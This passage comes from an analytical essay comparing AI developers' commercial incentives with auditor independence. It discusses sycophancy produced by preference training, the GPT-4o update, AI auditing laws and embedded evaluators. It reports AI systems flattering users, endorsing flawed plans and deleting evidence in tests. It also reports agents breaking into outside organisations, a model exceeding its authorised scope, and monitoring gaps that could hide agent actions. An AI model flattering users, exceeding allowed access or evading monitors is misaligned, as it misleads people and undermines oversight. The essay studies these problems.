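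Anthropic also needs the growth to cover its obligations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, total about $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, though the payments are spread over roughly two decades. An audit firm that loses a client can move staff to other work, but an AI developer must often pay for computers whether or not anyone uses them.

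### Leaving without an announcement

Many of Anthropic's biggest customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or stop their spending at any time, a risk that Muppidi and Hirsch also identify in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, but a company that moves its work to another AI model usually doesn't. A customer can therefore withdraw all its spending from a developer as quietly as Enron could have withdrawn its consulting fees from Andersen. If the 90 per cent chance of withdrawal assumed earlier for the consulting fees had applied to Enron's whole $55 million, Andersen's break-even chance of exposure would have been about 9.5 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

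Customers seem to switch developers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp. In the same article, the chief financial officer of Fireblocks, a digital-assets company, says that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on one supplier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Customers who upgrade that often are choosing again several times a year, even if many stay with the same company.

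Customers may also leave a model they dislike. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, after growing far faster in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of three Claude Opus models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he mentions seasonal effects as another possibility.

Other evidence suggests that switching is harder than this. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47 per cent said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service the next day. But a company that couldn't cope with losing its supplier overnight may still be able to replace it over six months, as companies do with auditors.

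Switching AI systems for a single awkward question takes almost no effort. A finance manager who wants to hear that a partnership is independent can put the same facts to a second system in a minute, or reword them for the first. Opinion shopping among accounting firms takes meetings and may require disclosure.

### How approval gets into training

Customers also influence AI systems by rating their answers. A common training method works in three steps:

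1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Some are paid raters, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores corresponds to the odds that people prefer one answer to the other.
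3. The developer adjusts the AI system to produce answers that score higher.

Suppose 100 people each describe a plan with a hidden legal flaw and choose between two answers, one that points out the flaw and one that praises the plan. Twenty people understand the flaw once it is pointed out and choose the first answer. The other eighty can't judge, and sixty of them choose the praise because it is pleasant and sounds equally expert. Praise wins by 60 to 40, although nobody wanted bad advice.

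The third step can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. In a standard version of the method, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the system for moving far from its original behaviour, and a number β sets how heavy the penalty is. If praise beats criticism with odds of 1.5, and the system originally praised flawed plans with odds of o, the best it can do after training is to praise them with odds of

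o × 1.5^(1/β)

If the system originally praised 20 per cent of flawed plans, o is 0.25. With β at 0.2, the trained system praises about 65 per cent of them, and with β at 0.1, about 94 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a system's tendency to flatter can become much stronger than its raters' preference for flattery.

Data on which AI answers people prefer show a bias towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models, which are trained on such choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But the system they tracked was already sycophantic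 before it was trained on preferences, and only some kinds of sycophancy grew during that training. So preferences probably aren't the sole cause. A system that learns from human writing will also pick up the habit of agreeing with people.

An auditor who gives way is usually yielding to one particular client. An AI model can become sycophantic without any customer making a threat or any employee deciding that a wrong answer is acceptable. Forty million small subscribers have no individual bargaining power, but if most of them like answers that agree with them, their combined ratings push the model toward agreement.

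### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and endorsing bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations within a week.

In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model was too supportive and not sincere.

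The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May), explains that the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It thought that each change in the update looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

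It also describes how the update got through testing. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm their impression. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were in much the same position as Andersen's standards group on the Raptors, since they noticed the problem but could not stop the release. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

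These are OpenAI's own accounts, and the company had reason to present the episode as a technical mistake. The accounts document each step from users' approval to training to a worse adviser, though they don't show that anyone wanted a flattering product. Because those steps are documented, the case is better evidence than most of what is known about auditors' private incentives.

OpenAI then learned that some customers liked the agreeable model. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. It then made GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and users may have missed the old model for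 other reasons, but a company that reduces sycophancy can expect some of its customers to object.

### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared how 11 leading models and human advisers responded to people who described something they had done. The models endorsed the person's actions 50 per cent more often than humans did, including when the person mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

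They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, randomly assigned to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who got sycophantic advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

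The last result matters most for the developer's incentives, because the people the system misled would have rated it higher. The study measured intentions just after a conversation, so it can't show how many of these people later behaved differently. It also covered only personal conflicts, where a human friend might take the person's side too.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and brief conversations with these chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. They also tended to regard the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed with them as biased. A client who hires a lenient auditor generally knows the auditor is lenient, but these participants didn't seem to recognize the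 bias of the chatbots they preferred.

A test of sycophancy that counts every changed answer as a fault would penalise a system for accepting a good correction. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases, but roughly three-quarters of these changes were from wrong to right. In about 15 per cent of all cases, a model gave up a correct answer.

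Law and tax are harder to test, because the correct answer is often disputed. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking models about court cases with a false fact built into the question, such as why a judge had dissented when the judge had actually joined the majority. Models from 2023 often supplied a reason instead of correcting the mistake. They may have been deferring to the user, but they may equally have lacked information about how the judge voted. Newer systems are probably better informed, and in the audit experiment described earlier the strongest ones resisted the client, though not always the audit partner.

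A sycophantic answer to a manager can harm people outside the conversation. If the system agrees that a doubtful partnership is independent, the manager may go ahead in good faith, and lenders bear the loss. Managers who know the plan is wrong could use the answer as cover, much as they could use contrived legal advice.

### Selling the adviser along with everything else

An audit firm that also sold consulting had more to lose by displeasing a client, and some AI companies sell a much wider range of things. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing, sell their own AI models and resell Claude to their cloud customers. When they resell Claude, they bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that these sales supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in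 the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

By Reuters' calculation, the cloud companies' fees came to about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion in 2025. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost, a practice OpenAI has criticised as inflating Anthropic's figures. Subtracting the fees would have reduced the share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue that came through cloud companies from 47 per cent to about 43. That is still far more than any single customer supplies, so if one of the three resellers stopped promoting Claude, it could hurt Anthropic more than losing its largest customer.

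The prospectus describes the cloud companies as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms, and might favour their own models in pricing, product placement or sales incentives. It is only an inference that a cloud company's AI adviser would steer customers towards its owner's products, or that Anthropic would soften Claude to please a reseller.

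Developers also increasingly sell both AI systems that do work and AI systems that check it. OpenAI's Codex writes software and reviews software written by people or other AI systems. If a customer uses it for both jobs, a strict review makes OpenAI's own product look worse. An auditor checking a computer system that its own consultants installed would have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI also send engineers to help large customers build systems on their models. A developer could offset this conflict by marketing its reviewer as strict, since customers harmed by faulty code have good reason to want a strict one. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers actually favour their maker's agents, because the commercial relationship alone doesn't show whether they do.

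Advertisers are customers who take no part in the conversation. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let advertisers influence the answers. Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, it now earns more when people use ChatGPT for longer, and people in the experiments above wanted to return to the system that agreed with them. Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business, so nearly all its income comes from selling AI. This spares it some conflicts of interest but leaves it with little other income if its AI customers leave.

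### Why developers might refuse anyway

Developers publish rules for how their systems should behave, some of which customers can't override. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's own rules take priority over instructions from the business that deploys the model, which take priority over the user's. The spec also instructs the model not to be sycophantic. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets businesses restrict or adjust what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. A few prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter who asks.

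Like professional standards, such rules help a developer by letting its salespeople tell an insistent customer that the answer is fixed. They are weaker than professional standards because the developer writes them and can change them. Rules against flattery also leave a lot to judgement. A business can legitimately ask for a friendly, encouraging assistant, but instructions to please users can soften the assistant's warnings, as in the fraud experiment described earlier.

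Some developers have also turned down money. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the US Department of Defense to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth up to $200 million, compared with the $4.6 billion Anthropic earned in 2025. The dispute was over conspicuous uses that Anthropic had ruled out in writing, whereas clients usually press auditors over estimates that could be defended either way.

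Anthropic's legal form may make refusals easier. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. That protects managers from shareholders who want more revenue, but it does not stop customers from leaving, and the prospectus warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors.

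Business customers may reward accuracy. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which are free to download, handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers were therefore willing to pay much more for a model they considered better, which is the opposite of the commodity market that Coffee feared in auditing. But many of them are programmers, who find out within minutes whether code runs. A company that asks whether a tax scheme is lawful may wait years for the tax authority's answer, and until then it cannot tell whether its adviser is accurate or merely agreeable.

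## Whether a developer's reputation or an outside auditor can discipline AI advice

People who can't judge an answer for themselves may trust it because of the developer's name, much as investors trust a company's accounts because of the auditor's name. The developer's reputation can keep the advice honest only if people discover bad advice and blame the developer for it, and enough customers then leave for something better.

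### One brand and many identical copies

Suppose a developer's system advises 400 million customers, each worth the same to the developer. DeAngelo's argument about size implies that the developer shouldn't mislead any one of them to keep a subscription. If exposure drove away one customer in a million, the developer would lose 400 customers, so misleading one to keep their subscription would be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.25 per cent.

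But a developer doesn't usually decide customer by customer. It trains one system for everybody, so it chooses how agreeable to be with all 400 million at once. Let g be the share of revenue that a more agreeable system would add, d the share the developer would lose if people found out, and p the chance of exposure. The agreeable system pays when

p < g / (g + d)

The formula no longer depends on the number of customers. If the agreeable system adds 2 per cent to revenue and exposure would cost 5 per cent, the developer gains on average whenever the chance of exposure is below about 29 per cent. A developer's size protects it from pressure by one customer, but not from a preference that most of its customers share.

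Bad advice is easier to find when the advisers are identical copies, because a test of one is evidence about all of them. A bad audit by a firm's Houston office is only weak evidence about its Chicago office. Anyone can test an AI system by posing as a client and typing in a doubtful plan, whereas testing an audit firm this way would mean setting up a company with false accounts. If the system approves unlawful plans in 2 per cent of these conversations, a tester who holds 200 of them has about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one approval.

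Researchers already test models in this way, as in the experiments with dice and deleted evidence. But they usually test the standard product and can't see the instructions that a particular company has added. Their results also go out of date quickly, since most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old. Krywko makes a similar point about professional auditors in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American), warning that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

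Investigators can also read what an AI system did, because developers can keep complete logs. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, but the logs survived when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 36 working years to read them all.

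METR used AI systems to do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. It had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and it worried about whether the AI readers were reporting accurately. Logs make a thorough investigation possible, but the investigators may need the developer's help. Logs of private advice are even harder to open to outsiders because they contain customers' secrets.

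### When the recipient likes the bad advice

A person who gets agreeable but wrong advice often has no complaint, and a lender who bears the loss may never learn that an AI system advised the borrower.

Suppose a system wrongly approves 100,000 managers' plans, one plan in ten causes a loss, one victim in ten learns that an AI system was involved, and one in ten of those victims goes public. About 100 stories would come out, so the developer would be nearly certain to face some embarrassment. But readers of those stories couldn't tell whether the system made 100,000 mistakes in a million answers or in a billion. A careless developer with few customers could be the subject of as many stories as a careful one with many. Only the developers, who hold the logs, could work out the error rates.

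A flaw in the system also reaches every customer at once. The sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only a few days because its flattery was absurd enough for users to notice. A system that was a little too willing to call a partnership independent could go uncorrected for much longer. But the developer can also correct a flaw for every customer at once, which no audit firm can do with its partners.

Finally, customers have to be able to find a better adviser. Coffee worried that a Big Four firm needs only to look no worse than its rivals. That could apply to AI developers too, since all 11 models in one of the sycophancy studies tended to be more agreeable than people. But customers have more choice of AI systems than large companies have of auditors, and switching is usually easier. Rivals can also differ a great deal. Rivasseau found that some models always deleted the evidence and others never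 did. If outsiders regularly published tests like that, a developer could lose customers by being worse than its rivals, even without a scandal.

### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

The disclosures of July to September 2026 are a rough test of whether customers punish AI developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies admitted similar incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of these incidents involved an Australian government website. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

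Neither company seems to have suffered anything like the collapse of Andersen, which no longer audited any listed company nine months after Enron filed for bankruptcy. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, and in November investors bought about $81 billion of its shares. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in mid-August, according to The Business Times, and about $50 billion in September.

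However, growth this fast can hide a large loss. If the disclosures cost Anthropic 5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, the company would have grown by about 55 per cent without them, instead of 47. If they cost it 23 per cent, the share of clients that ChuoAoyama lost in Japan, it would have grown by about 91 per cent. Since Anthropic had grown far faster in the second quarter than in the third, the revenue figures can't rule out even the larger loss. Numbers of departing users or cancelled contracts would be better evidence, but customers who move their work to another model rarely announce it.

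OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In September Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Delaying a product is expensive when rivals keep selling theirs. OpenAI may have done so out of concern for its reputation, but it could equally have feared regulators or more break-ins. California has since sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

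The comparison with Andersen is also weaker than it looks. Andersen mainly sold its signature, which lost value when the firm approved false accounts. An AI system that breaks into another company may still give good tax advice, and some customers may take the break-in as a sign of how capable it is. The break-in harmed Hugging Face but left most of OpenAI's customers unharmed. Andersen's clients also had to leave quickly once it was indicted, while OpenAI's customers have had no such reason to hurry.

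A scandal about advice would be a better test of whether reputation disciplines developers, but the only clear case so far is the GPT-4o update, which some users disliked and others missed. Current evidence suggests that a developer can keep growing after a serious safety failure. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if customers learned that the system had been misleading them.

### Borrowing an auditor's reputation

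AI developers, and companies that use AI, can also pay an outside auditor to vouch for them. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, asks how well gatekeeper theory fits the firms that offer this service. By "AI gatekeepers" she means people and firms that check AI, and not AI systems that do the checking. She divides them into three groups:

- **Established firms**, mainly auditors and law firms, which already have a reputation from other work. A bank might ask its usual auditor to test whether its AI system for approving loans discriminates against some applicants.
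- **New specialists**, such as ORCAA, an auditing consultancy founded by the writer Cathy O'Neil, and BABL AI, which offers the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring software.
- **Public bodies and publicly accredited firms**, which certify that a system meets a particular law. The main example is the EU's "notified bodies", which governments approve to assess products. The German inspection company TÜV is likely to become one for AI.

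Langenbucher argues that new specialists have no reputation to lose yet, so it may be rational for them to win business with overly positive certificates. The earlier formula for an audit firm's size supports this. A specialist with only two other clients, both of which would leave after a scandal, gains by approving a bad system unless the chance of exposure is at least 33 per cent. For a firm with a thousand other clients, the threshold was 0.1 per cent. She accepts that some newcomers will work hard to earn a good reputation instead. This is most likely if their certificates are public and buyers can compare them.

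Established audit firms have more to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies whose AI they check. It is also unclear whether a bad AI certificate would hurt their main business. Some large clients kept KPMG as their auditor after its tax shelter scandal, and audit clients might likewise treat a failed AI certificate as separate from the firm's audit work. In that case the firm would be vouching for the AI without really putting its reputation at risk.

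Accredited bodies rely less on reputation, because a public authority approves them in advance and supervises them afterwards. But the Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the EU's system of technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private organisations.

Most of these checks are also optional. A company that expects an unfavourable report need not commission one, and an auditor then has nothing to withhold. Langenbucher expects many companies to commission audits anyway, because investors, business partners and insurers will want reassurance and because good documentation helps in a lawsuit.

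### Why she opposes strict liability

If new auditors have no reputation to lose, lawmakers could instead make them pay whenever a system they approved causes harm. Langenbucher rejects this, mainly because AI auditors lack settled rules to apply. An accountant knows roughly what "going concern" means, but specialists disagree about "fairness" and "explainability". The laws are new and vague, and many require a forecast of what a system might do, so an auditor could make a reasonable judgement that everyone later considers wrong. Insurers would find the risk hard to price, and auditors would protect themselves by demanding far more precautions than make sense.

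She adds that the public will read too much into a certificate. An auditor may have tested a hiring system for one kind of bias, with limited access to the model and its data, while job applicants assume that the whole product is safe. Strict liability would then punish the auditor for a fault it couldn't have found.

Under strict liability, courts would not have to judge how careful the auditor had been, but they would still have to decide whether the certificate was wrong. When a company's accounts are false, a restatement usually shows it, but AI systems have no equivalent. Langenbucher's objection is therefore strong when the auditor certifies fairness and weaker when the auditor certifies a factual claim, such as that a developer's monitoring records everything its agents do.

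Even ordinary negligence is hard to apply, as Langenbucher shows with the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company had hired TÜV Rheinland to do the assessments required to sell the implants in the EU. A patient argued that TÜV could have uncovered the fraud by checking delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that inspectors had no general duty to check such records or visit unannounced, and left liability to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts held it liable for the same conduct.

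The EU later required unannounced visits, which improved the checks without making inspectors liable for every bad product. Germany and the United States also responded to their accounting scandals mostly by changing how auditors work. After Wirecard, Germany made auditors more liable to the companies that hire them but gave investors no new right to sue.

### Publishing the test and checking the auditor

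Langenbucher would have AI auditors publish their general testing methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each system they assess. For example, an auditor of AI advice might publish how it tests whether a system gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, then publish each system's result without revealing the developer's secrets. Policymakers and rival auditors could criticise the methods, and buyers could see which auditors use strict methods.

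She recognises that an auditor loses a commercial advantage when competitors can copy its methods, and that a method everyone adopts early may become the standard before anyone knows whether it is good. She thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting, because otherwise outsiders may never find out that an auditor has failed, and in that case its reputation can't restrain it.

A third and possibly more serious drawback is that developers who know exactly how auditors test for sycophancy can train a system to pass the test without making it more honest in other conversations. An auditor could publish the kind of test it uses but keep the actual questions secret and change them each time. This would resemble the unannounced visits in Gujarat.

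She also proposes that AI auditors be accredited and independent of their clients, like the EU's notified bodies, which may not sell consulting that could compromise their judgement. Each client would have a committee, similar to an audit committee, whose members understand both the technology and the law. In one review she cites, 40 per cent of companies gave a board committee responsibility for AI in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2024. But she doubts that many directors are both independent and knowledgeable about AI, and if Coffee is right that managers still choose the auditor, a committee alone probably won't solve the problem.

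### Who hires the auditor under the new laws

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York regulate the same companies, but neither requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has instead passed two laws on who may conduct audits. The table compares the Illinois law with California's SB 813 and the EU's AI Act.

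| Law | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does the company have to use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | The company that wants an assessment | The same company, at market rates | No |
| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | Usually the system's maker | The maker, under a private contract | Only for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition |

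In each case, the company under review normally chooses its own auditor. In Gujarat, this arrangement led auditors to report many polluting factories as clean.

The American laws do contain some protections. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois bill, since enacted, under which the auditor's fee may not depend on the result and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. The final text of SB 813, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has a similar ban on payments that depend on the result. But Enron's fees to Andersen didn't formally depend on the result either. Andersen feared losing future work, and an AI developer that must hire an auditor every year can likewise hire a different one the next year.

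The small number of clients makes this worse. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026. Suppose only those six need such audits, and three specialist firms audit two each. A firm that criticises one client risks half of its income from this work. If criticism would lose it that client and exposure would lose it both, approving a bad report is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. A large accounting firm would depend less on either client, which is an argument for letting the Big Four into the market despite their conflicts of interest.

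The Illinois auditor should at least have broad access. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's report must describe how far the developer complied with the law and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The public will see less, because the developer only has to publish a high-level summary, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

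Employees may learn things that a yearly audit misses. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give employees who use it monthly updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Thezvi's *AI #190* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October without giving a good explanation. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were related to the researchers' safety work.

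Under SB 813, a California agency will designate expert organisations to assess AI systems, but using one is voluntary and a designation doesn't mean the state endorses the system. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place will be relevant evidence but won't settle the case. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Developers would then have had a reason to buy a certificate even if nobody trusted it. Partnoy calls this kind of legal privilege a "regulatory licence", which credit rating agencies could sell even after their ratings had lost credibility.

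The second California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register, and the state can remove an auditor from it. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, which limits one of the influences on the Big Four's staff. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026), but the Illinois duty and the California register both start after 2027.

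A regulator could choose the auditor instead. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission appoint outside auditors when it inspects a very large online platform. The AI Act has a narrower exception. Langenbucher writes that the public supervisor must act as the notified body when police or immigration authorities put certain biometric systems into use.

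A more basic limit is that the Illinois audit covers only whether a developer complies with the state's rules on frontier AI frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could pass every year while its system told managers that their doubtful partnerships were lawful. New York City's bias audits come closer to testing the quality of advice, but they cover only software for hiring decisions, and the auditor needs no licence.

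### Evaluators inside the developers

Developers have also promised to accept outside audits without a law requiring them. In the White House accord, six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, which described the accord as a promise to "self-police". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in it and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

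Earlier in September, Anthropic had committed itself to "embedded" evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI has since announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the accord. ITPro describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
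- METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models after training.
- Goodfire will help analyse models during training and publish what it finds, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work sounds more like consulting than auditing. It will be useful if it makes the models better, but a firm that helps a developer improve a model isn't well placed to vouch for that model to outsiders. American law bars a company's auditor from designing its accounting systems for the same reason.

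The terms of these arrangements matter as much as the choice of evaluator. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, completed a pilot review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, and published a summary on 22 October. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some staff. The evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

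These evaluators did report unwelcome findings, but the public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report that went to OpenAI. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it removed. A listed company can't edit its auditor's opinion like this. Apollo's terms appear better. Six of its specialists will spend four months on the project and publish two reports, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential data and some evidence, but not to remove conclusions because they are unfavourable.

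Access may influence these organisations much as fees influence auditors. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to study its next model, and METR needed OpenAI to raise its processing limits in the Hugging Face investigation. A developer could punish a critical report by granting less access next time, perhaps citing security. Outsiders would find this as hard to notice as a cut in an auditor's consulting work. Developers do have legitimate security concerns, and The Straits Times reports that they worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. The four agreements give no sign that OpenAI has used access this way, and it gave METR and Redwood more access than outsiders usually get.

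Congress may take some of these choices away from developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the leading developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who runs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. A paper she co-wrote in September warns that developers could capture their evaluators. It also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. The questions Broadband Breakfast lists for the next Congress include who would license the auditors and who would pay them.
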